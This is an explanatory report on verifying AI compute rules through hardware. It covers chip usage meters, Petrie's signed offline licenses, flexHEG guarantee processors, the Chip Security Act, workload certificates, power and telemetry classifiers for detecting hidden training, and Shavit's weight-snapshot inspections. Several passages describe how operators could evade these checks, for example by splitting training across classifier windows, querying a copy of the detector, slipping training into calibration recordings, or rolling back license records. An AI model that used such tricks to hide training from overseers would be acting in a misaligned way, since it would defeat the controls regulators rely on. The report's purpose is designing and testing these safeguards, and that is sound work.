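The operator also has easier options, such as stopping the agent, removing it from the service, or running it in an offline mode that writes the readings to ordinary files. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives the commands for all three. The operator can also configure how often the agent collects data and which readings it takes. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate since version 1.5. The signature can show that the report came from Nvidia, but it doesn't make the operator's readings more reliable. These features are reasonable in a tool that helps owners keep their own machines healthy. Fleet Intelligence also provides attestation only for Blackwell and newer chips on systems outside confidential mode, which excludes H100s because they belong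 to the older Hopper generation.

Nvidia's attestation already supplies three fields of the periodic report: the chip's identity, its firmware version and the verifier's challenge. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation tool includes an option for a nonce, which can carry the challenge. The attestation does not supply the protected counter or the chain.

How soon chips could have trustworthy counters depends on the attacker the counters have to withstand. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for his cycle-counting license scheme would take three months and a more robust version six, using only firmware. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 governance mechanisms into four levels of feasibility: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Cloud billing records and coarse monitoring of power use are in the first level. On-chip metering of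 FLOP is in the third, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari based the ratings on a literature review, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware. One estimate in that literature is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

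Ansari compares three ways of building a meter. The cheapest adapts the existing performance counters. Because firmware interfaces give access to those counters, Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined opponent, but good enough for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against physical attacks. For international agreements, Ansari favors a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This processor is easier to protect but is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip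 down.

### What a perfect count leaves open

Even a perfect FLOP count would not show what work the chips did, which model it produced, or whether other chips went unreported. It would also include training runs that crashed and had to be restarted, which a rule may or may not be meant to cover. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore treat the total as a budget that the data center's operator has to account for. The operator declares which jobs used the chip-hours, and the verifier checks the declarations, for instance by re-running parts of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

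## What do expiring licenses and compute allowances add?

A signed usage report reaches the verifier only after the chip has done the work, and the chip keeps running even if the operator withholds the report. Under *offline licensing*, the chip instead stops once it has used up an allowance signed by a regulator, and resumes only when the operator loads a new one. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip can check a license without connecting to the regulator.

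The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, but by January 2024 smugglers were already getting around the rules. That month, *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggested that exported chips should need an operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A hardened security module would block the chip if the license had lapsed or the firmware was out of date. This would make smuggling less worthwhile, since a chip is worth much less if it stops working after a week. Kulp and colleagues at RAND made a similar proposal the same month.

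Following the RAND report, O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into a license, a meter and a throttling action. The license sets how much work the chip may do, and the meter tracks that work. When the allowance runs out, the throttling action stops the chip, slows it down, or cuts off one capability, such as memory transfers. Intel already sells licenses that unlock certain functions on its chips, under the name Intel On Demand. Those locks only have to stop customers from using functions they haven't paid for, but a compute limit may have to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it.

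### Petrie's license check

Petrie worked the idea out in detail for chips that already exist, using the clock-cycle meter described earlier. His license is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a license number, all under the regulator's signature. After a secure boot, the chip's firmware does the following:

1. It looks in permanent memory for a license.
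2. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key.
3. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than the last one used, and that the allowance is a reasonable figure (not a negative one, for example).
4. If there is no valid license, it sends an error message and blocks all computation.
5. If there is one, it records the license number as used and adds the allowance to the meter.
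6. It runs the meter down as the clock ticks. At zero it halts the chip and goes back to step 1.

The license number prevents an operator from loading the same license twice, and the chip's identity prevents the operator from sharing one license among thousands of chips. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which includes the regulator's public key, so it could swap the key or leave the license check out of a later version. A rival state that distrusts the manufacturer's attestation has the same reason to distrust its license check.

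Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.75 billion cycles per second, a realistic speed for an H100, the license lasts 10^15 / (1.75 × 10^9) = 571,000 seconds, or about 6.6 days. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so one license permits at most about 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the chip would perform about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP before the license ran out.

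### From a count to a limit

With a counter alone, the verifier has to assume that a chip whose reports have stopped is running at full speed. With licenses, the verifier can calculate a maximum before any report arrives, because it knows how many licenses the regulator has issued. If there are L licenses, each permitting at most A FLOP, the total compute C of the licensed chips satisfies

C ≤ L × A

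A regulator that issues no more than 17,500 of Petrie's sample licenses can be sure that the licensed chips together won't exceed 10^25 FLOP, provided that the license check holds and the chips use 16-bit numbers. It can also refuse to renew a license until it receives the chip's latest report. An operator who withholds reports can then use only the compute left in his existing allowances.

In a large cluster, that remainder can still be too much. Ten thousand H100s with one fresh license each can perform up to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP after the regulator stops issuing licenses, a little over half of a 10^25 limit. A hundred thousand can perform up to 5.7 × 10^25, so their owner could finish a forbidden run on the licenses they already have. To prevent that, the regulator would have to issue licenses that last less than 28 hours.

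A limit in clock cycles also restricts work that the rule was never meant to cover. Ten thousand chips that answer users' requests around the clock use up 17,500 licenses in under twelve days, even if they do no training. The regulator has to issue more to keep the service running. After 29 days it will have issued about 43,750 licenses, which the operator could have used to train a 10^25 FLOP model at 40% utilization instead. An allowance in FLOP would reduce this problem for chips that do little arithmetic per cycle, but it wouldn't distinguish training from heavy inference.

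A chip's license also doesn't refer to any model, so ten thousand chips can train the same model while each stays within its own allowance. The regulator can add up the licenses it has issued to a company, but the total doesn't show how many were used for a single training run.

Licensing mainly adds leverage to demand other evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an arrangement in which chips receive new licenses only after auditors have seen evidence that the chips' recent work followed the rules. An operator who can't produce the evidence loses the use of the chips. This leverage is especially valuable to a foreign state or treaty body, which can't fine anyone. But the arrangement is only as reliable as the evidence the auditors accept.

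### Weak points of the firmware design

An operator can roll back the record of used licenses, just as it can roll back a stored total, so that the chip accepts an old license again. Petrie's stronger remedy records each activation in the chip's one-way fuses. With 100 spare fuses, a chip can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime, enough for about 22 months if each lasts 6.6 days. Five years of continuous use would require 18-day licenses. Ten thousand chips, each with a fresh 18-day license, could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP without further permission. When fuses are scarce, the regulator therefore has reason to issue licenses too large to enforce the limit.

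Restarts use up fuses too, because a chip without protected rewritable memory loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off. The operator therefore can't gain running time by cutting the power, but an honest operator whose chip restarts every three days needs about twice as many licenses. Chips without this kind of memory could instead send the regulator a new request at every start, which would save fuses but make each restart depend on the regulator's reply.

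An operator might also save licenses for later. Petrie's sample license has no expiry date, so ten unused ones will run a chip for 66 days whenever the operator chooses, including after the regulator has ordered a halt. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. An expiry date would also help, but the chip would need a clock that the operator can't slow down.

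If the regulator's signing key leaked, anyone with it could produce unlimited valid licenses. Petrie would therefore require signatures from several regulators, for example two thirds of an approved group. The manufacturer's firmware key needs the same protection, since a thief or a bribed employee could use it to sign firmware without the license check. If a signed release let users skip the check by mistake, owners who hadn't updated their chips to a newer version could exploit the flaw indefinitely, and the regulator couldn't pressure them by withholding licenses they no longer needed.

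Petrie accepts that firmware can't rule out physical attacks on the meter or the halting mechanism. He relies on the cost of repeating such an attack across thousands of chips. In 2024 he thought manufacturers could deliver the firmware within 12 months in the best case, including to chips already sold, and follow it with more secure hardware in two to four years.

### Designs for future chips

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) moves the license check into the hardware and spreads it over thousands of small circuits. These are the security blocks that Ansari considers too small to protect well. Each block controls an essential chip function, such as addition or data routing, and has an allowance of zero operations when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a license valid only for that number. The block then checks the signature,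 adds the licensed operations to its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it performs.

This design avoids several weaknesses of the firmware version. Each license matches one random number, so an operator can't reuse it, and the main version of the block needs no fuses to track used licenses. The regulator's public key is part of the circuit, so no firmware update can replace it, and the block contains no secret that an attacker could extract. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation, in which a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

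The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. His more ambitious case is a state that has physical access to the chips and perhaps helped make them. The design has not yet been built, and Petrie expects such hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would replace the fixed license rule with a programmable one. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline, combined performance counters, a protected clock, and tamper detection that disables the chip. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a fuller version from Petrie and Aarne. In that version, a guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. The parties to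 an agreement could revise the rules later, but the processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether a state is vouching for past or future work. For a claim about past work, such as the compute used last month, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector would find. For a promise about future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before an attacker got through, because the state might later decide to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect these guarantees to have the most distinctive benefits in agreements between states, where there may be no cloud company or other intermediary that all sides trust.

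In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the chip, for instance in a modified network card, so it can check the chip's work without relying on what the chip reports. Petrie and Aarne also work through an example of counting the FLOP of a training run spread over many chips, which a license for a single chip can't do.

Petrie and Aarne aimed for hardware that would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. But they estimate that building a processor into all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the date of their report, the new chips would replace the older ones between the end of 2028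 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne therefore look closely at parts that other companies could add to finished chips, although an attacker may find those easier to detach.

Policy proposals have moved ahead of the engineering. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing and tamper-proof FLOP caps in a "pause button" for large training runs, but concede that some mechanisms, particularly those that need new hardware, are not ready for use. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) apply a signed license with a budget and an expiry date to AI agents already in use. People affected by an agent contribute money-like credits for or against it, and the balance determines how much compute it gets, up to a fixed safety ceiling. The paper's theorems concern how people would behave under these rules and take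 the licensing hardware as given.

### The dispute over remote disabling

Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches. In an August 2025 company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that Nvidia and AMD came under pressure that same summer to reassure China that their processors posed no security risk.

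Aarne, Fist and Withers had already replied to the security objection in 2024, arguing that operating licenses require neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. The owner knows about the lock, and the regulator needs no remote access to the chip. There is also no off command for an intruder to forge. Petrie calls his design a dead man's switch because the chip stops when its permission runs out. He chose this design partly because signals can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place.

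These replies deal with secrecy, but a chip that needs regular permission is still easier to disrupt than one that doesn't. Petrie acknowledges that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the regulator's keys, and he proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Cutting the connection to the regulator would also disable the chips once their allowances ran out, until the connection was restored. Petrie suggests issuing licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact. But 100,000 chips can exceed 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day, so licenses that leave a comfortable margin for outages can't also tightly limit large clusters. Faulty blocks could also stop legitimate work, though Petrie thinks chip designers can manage this risk as they do for other circuits.

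Owners may also worry about leaks. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request its licenses, and an owner can't easily tell whether random-looking data contains hidden information. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be open source so that outsiders can check it for hidden surveillance or control, but buyers would still need assurance that the manufactured chips match the published design.

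Between rival states, the central dispute is over who signs the licenses. If either of two rivals can sign alone, each can license its own chips without limit, but if both must sign, each can shut down the other's data centers by refusing. Requiring signatures from two thirds of a larger group protects against a stolen key but lets any bloc with more than a third of the signatures block everyone's licenses. O'Gara and colleagues regard the choice of issuer as mainly a policy question and warn that too much central control over chips could lead to surveillance and interfere with legitimate business. A state is unlikely to accept a rival's veto over data centers that its economy or armed forces depend on unless it gets the same veto over the rival's.

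### The Chip Security Act

American legislation has so far focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill goes somewhat beyond location, but its reported provisions include no usage meter, operating license or off-switch. If Congress later requires any of these, the study is the most likely starting point.

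The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it in March, and by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

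A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology. This tracking can reveal that a chip has left its registered data center, but a chip that stays there passes the check no matter what it computes.

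## How can records show what kind of work was done?

A chip that stays in its registered data center may be answering users' questions, training a new model or simulating the climate. Counting its operations can't reveal which, because all three jobs consist largely of the same multiplications and additions.

Training a language model on a piece of text takes a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the errors. An optimizer update then adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. For each weight and token, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP and the backward pass about 4, for the total of 6 used earlier to estimate training compute. Training a model with 10^11 weights on 10^12 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The trained model uses the same amount of compute to process 3 × 10^12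 tokens for its users.

Memory traffic distinguishes training from decode, when a chip writes an answer one token at a time. It is less useful for distinguishing training from prefill, when the chip reads the user's prompt before answering. The chip processes the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it is in training.

The verifier therefore needs other evidence to identify the workload. The prover can declare each job and let trusted software on the chips check the declaration, or the verifier can try to recognize the job from signs such as power draw.

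### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues develop the declaration route as "hardware-backed workload certificates". They assume that every AI chip and main processor in a cluster has tamper-evident secure boot, which ensures that specific system software runs underneath the prover's own programs.

When the prover loads a job, he attaches a declaration in a fixed format. In it, he states whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. He doesn't separately describe the code he loads, since the system software can read it.

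The system software must then check the declaration by analyzing the code, the data that moves through the cluster, or both. During training, for example, the weights are used in *all-reduce* operations, in which the chips pool their results, and are the cluster's main output at the end. During inference, the memory that holds the weights shouldn't change, so if it changes every second, a declaration of inference is false.

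A dishonest prover could get past such a simple check by leaving the declared weights untouched and storing corrections in memory labeled as users' data. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could also hide trained weights in output that looks harmless, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as an input, so they want evidence of the cluster's internal activity. The system software could run the checks, or the verifier could run them in a TEE on the cluster without fully disclosing them to the prover. The software could also sign a log of the data for the verifier to test later. A full log would be enormous, and some proposals would save only occasional snapshots of the weights.

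The protocol also has to cover the connections between chips. An operator could build a cluster in which only some chips run the system software. The others could exchange data without logging it, or a modified main processor could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip require its neighbors to present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that they run the same protocol. Alternatively, the main processor could list every chip in the workload certificate, so that the verifier notices an addition or omission. Either way, the operator might swap a chip after the check. Encrypted connections, repeated challenges, electronic measurements or tamper-evident cameras would make this harder.

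The central step is to establish what a program does, and where its model and data are, when the prover has tried to obscure both. Baker and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2025. The scheme also relies on the chips being secure, so states might have to replace those they can't trust.

### Recognizing a workload from outside

In 2021, Nvidia built a workload detector into some of its gaming cards to make them less attractive to cryptocurrency miners. When the card's firmware and driver detected Ethereum mining, they slowed it down. Miners eventually found ways around the limiter. The limiter had to detect only one well-known algorithm, whereas training programs vary widely.

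*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' work for AI regulation. Coarse methods could use data the companies already have for billing and compare it with what customers declare. The paper cited classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers more than 3,000 AI jobs. These classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that accuracy under deliberate evasion had still not been tested systematically.

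Several researchers have tested whether hardware measurements can show what kind of work was done. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including utilization, memory use, temperature and power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current sensor clamped around a GPU's power cables, so the operator does not control the measurement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor to check whether the work matched what was declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility.

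| Study | Hardware | Data | Main result | Disguises the detector had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 1,404 runs: 867 training (421 disguised), 352 inference, 185 other | 98.2% accuracy | 92.2% on average, 43–87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
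| Kimpson | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows with training flagged | Included in the main result |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | 200 simulated 5-minute traces of each kind | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | As little as 27% of 5-minute windows |

Rahman and Tajdari played both attacker and defender over five rounds. The attacker disguised training, for example by mixing it with inference, slowing the chip's clock, or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The defender then retrained the classifier on the new examples. The classifier detected every disguise it had already been trained on, and at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's internals. It sometimes placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training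 filled less than half of each. It also ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. These tricks escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the defender retrained the classifier.

The classifier mislabeled about 3% of non-training work as training. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a single chip doing permitted work continuously would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine many windows before acting, but the classifier may repeat the same mistake whenever a certain program runs.

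These results also assume that nobody has falsified the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would need chips that protect the counters from tampering, sign the readings, and attest the monitoring software, which is more protection than Nvidia's current monitoring tools provide.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the problem with their external sensor. They recorded 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less power and the current briefly dips. The disguise that was hardest to detect used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, and surrounded the short updates with ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98%. They developed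 the rule to catch this disguise, so it may work less well against new ones. The four disguises were 28% to 69% slower than ordinary full fine-tuning.

A facility needs only a few power meters, which are easier to install than a sensor on every GPU. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculation, when power use is high, and communication, when it falls. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In their simulations, the best way for an operator to hide training was to vary the amount of work between optimizer updates. The strongest version of this disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of runs. In small training experiments, this kind of disguise needed 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. Nobody has yet tested the detector on measurements from a real facility,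 and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm.

Another method is to send test computations to the GPU and time them, since other work on the chip slows them down. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) reports that these delays reveal patterns of use without trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters. The delays are better evidence that a chip is busy than of what it is computing.

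Limiting communication between chips could restrict training without anyone having to recognize it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The remaining capacity would be enough for the text of users' requests and answers, but too little for the corrections that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not access to the operator's code.

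### Comparing the declaration with the power draw

A verifier can also combine the two approaches by checking whether the chip's power draw matches the work the prover has declared. Scher and Thiergart thought power readings would rarely be enough to classify a state's workloads, but that temporary access to its code would help by supplying correctly labeled examples. Kimpson tested a version of this idea with a small language model of 168 million weights. He recorded the GPU's current while it processed prompts, generated answers or sat idle, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector classified anything sufficiently different from them as undeclared work.

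The detector had not been given any examples of AI training, but it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was idle for almost all of that time and served users for less than half an hour, so the test is weak evidence of the false alarm rate in a busy data center.

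The method's main weakness is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chip. If the recording leaves out a permitted job, the alarm sounds whenever that job runs, so the verifier can notice the problem. It is more dangerous if the operator secretly trains during the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the calibration recordings would exceed it. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of those recordings raised the threshold enough to hide one kind of covert training completely, without causing extra false alarms. Testing the detector with known training didn't reveal the problem, because the detector still flagged ordinary training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

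Declarations also make power readings more useful for estimating how much work a chip did. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the values multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so many different amounts of computation can produce the same power reading. Using measurements on A100 GPUs, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions apply. If the same percentages applied to the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for four weeks, the operator could hide about 10^25 FLOP in the first case and 1.4 × 10^24 in the second.

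### Scientific computing, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Ansari notes that power consumption alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling. More detailed measurements can, at least for the programs researchers have tried. The non-AI programs that Rahman and Tajdari tested included physics simulations, video processing and mining. But scientists write new programs all the time, and a classifier may mislabel one that wasn't in its training data. Kimpson's detector raised an alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, which is correct if the rule requires every job to be declared. The alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so someone still has to find out what it was. Recording a reference for every program could be a heavy burden for a supercomputing center with hundreds of users.

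Even routine inference can be mistaken for training. When Kimpson applied a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened against disguises, it labeled every window of prompt reading as training. Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary classifier made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one kind of hidden training entirely. Kimpson and colleagues also warn in the facility simulation that large batches of inference may have a rhythm similar to training.

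A verifier who recognizes work as training can't tell from that alone whether it broke the rule. An agreement might allow a company to fine-tune existing models but forbid it to train a large new one, and both involve backward passes and optimizer updates. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also react to permitted fine-tuning, and that the rhythm doesn't show how large a run is. The verifier would need a count of the operations and evidence of which model the run started from.

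Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify from records, because much of the work is inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an optimizer update makes successful behavior more likely. Suppose the model trains on everything it generates. Generation takes 2 FLOP per weight per token and training takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But generating text one token at a time uses little of a chip's capacity. At 5% utilization for generation and 40% for training, generation takes (2 / 0.05) / (2 / 0.05 + 6 / 0.4) = 73% of the chip-hours. If separate chips handle generation, a perfect classifier would label almost three quarters of the run's chip-hours as inference.

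None of these studies lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of training it tested. The nearest substitute is Rahman and Tajdari's test of training mixed with inference, at up to twenty parts inference to one part training. In that round, their classifier detected 87–100% of disguises it had not seen before. This is encouraging for detecting reinforcement learning that alternates between generating and training on the same chips, but it doesn't help with chips that only generate.

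Chips that generate text for training do the same work as chips that serve users. The difference is where the text goes afterwards, which a sensor on a single chip can't detect. Workload certificates could show it if they recorded that one job's output became another job's training data. If the operator stored the text and trained on it months later, the verifier would need evidence about the later run and its data.

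## How can sampled weight snapshots reveal an undeclared training run?

Chips that train a model have to hold it in memory, however the operator describes the run. In Shavit's 2023 design for monitoring AI training, firmware on each chip occasionally records the weights in memory, and inspectors later read the records on a random sample of chips. For each record, the owner has to produce a *training transcript*, which contains the data, settings and checkpoints needed to repeat the run. An owner who hid a large run must then reveal it, forge a transcript, or refuse and arouse suspicion.

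### What the firmware records

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into shards of millions or billions of numbers and give each chip a shard. At a random moment, the firmware does the following:

1. It interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It sends a copy of the shard to the server's main processor, which saves it in the owner's own storage.
3. It calculates a hash of the shard.
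4. It stores the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

The hash commits the owner to the shard without revealing it. The owner also has to keep the copy, because small hardware differences make every re-run of the training produce slightly different weights, and therefore a completely different hash. The verifier needs the original shard to judge how close a re-run came.

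Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each one and restore the real model afterwards. Shavit's design therefore gives the firmware a small, constant chance of interrupting the chip at every clock cycle, so the time since the last snapshot doesn't help predict the next. At an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of going 30 days without one. A central server could trigger the snapshots instead, but the owner might delay its signal long enough to swap the weights.

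One shard can identify a whole run because it contains so many weights. Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, more than 2^1,000,000 different shards would be possible. Which one training produces depends almost entirely on the code, the settings, the random starting point and the order of the data. Training updates to one shard also depend on the whole model's errors, so the shard reflects what happened on the other chips too.

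A shard alone, though, doesn't show how large the model was or how much computation went into it. The verifier learns both from the training transcript, after checking that the training it describes produced the weights, which is itself a hard problem.

### How many chips to inspect

The chips could report their hashes remotely, but an owner with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat a chip's signing and firmware checks. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage, so he relies on physical inspection. An inspector confirms that the chip's serial number matches the one selected from a registry of owners, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

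The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m / T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected per monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| H | Size of run that counts as large, in FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day |
| T | Length of the run in days |
| C | Number of chips the owner has |
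| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period in days |

The formula comes from the probability that every inspection finds nothing. A run of H FLOP needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). A participating chip recorded at least one snapshot during a period of length T_m with probability 1 − e^(−f × T_m). The product of these two probabilities is q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. All s inspections in a period find nothing with probability (1 − q)^s. Over T/T_m periods, the probability of finding nothing is (1 − q)^(s × T/T_m), which must be no more than 1 − p.

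One of Shavit's examples is PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s, each capable of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and let the run and the monitoring period both last 30 days:

- Chips needed: 2.56 × 10^24 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) = 988
- Share of the owner's chips: 988 / 100,000 = 0.00988
- Chance that a participating chip has a snapshot: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) = 0.950
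- Chance that one inspection finds evidence: q = 0.00988 × 0.950 = 0.00938
- Inspections for 90% detection: log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00938) = 244 a month

That is about 2,970 inspections a year. Shavit's table lists the inspections per year needed for 90% detection, with monthly monitoring and 0.1 snapshots a day. It gives 2,980, which fits the same run spread over a whole year on 82 chips. The last three rows project the compute for larger models like Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind.

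| Run | FLOP | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
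| Chinchilla, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run within a year. Sampling works well only for runs that occupy a large share of an owner's chips. To catch a run the size of GPT-3 among 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine almost a quarter of the chips every year.

### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

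A snapshot shows a violation only if the firmware took it after the model had received more than H FLOP, because until then the owner could still have stopped within the rules. If a run ends at 1.01H, only a snapshot from its last 1% would reveal the violation, so inspectors would almost certainly miss it. If the run continues to 2H, any snapshot from its second half is evidence, and the formula applies to that half.

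The PaLM row thus guarantees 90% detection only for runs of at least 5.12 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who wants to catch every run above a legal limit can set H at half the limit, which roughly doubles the inspections. Shavit thinks missing a smaller violation may matter little, because models improve slowly as compute increases.

### A worldwide inspectorate

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, especially if a government told them to. For an international scheme, Shavit therefore treats all the world's chips as if they had one owner. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Catching the run within 30 days with 90% probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors would be needed, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International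 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

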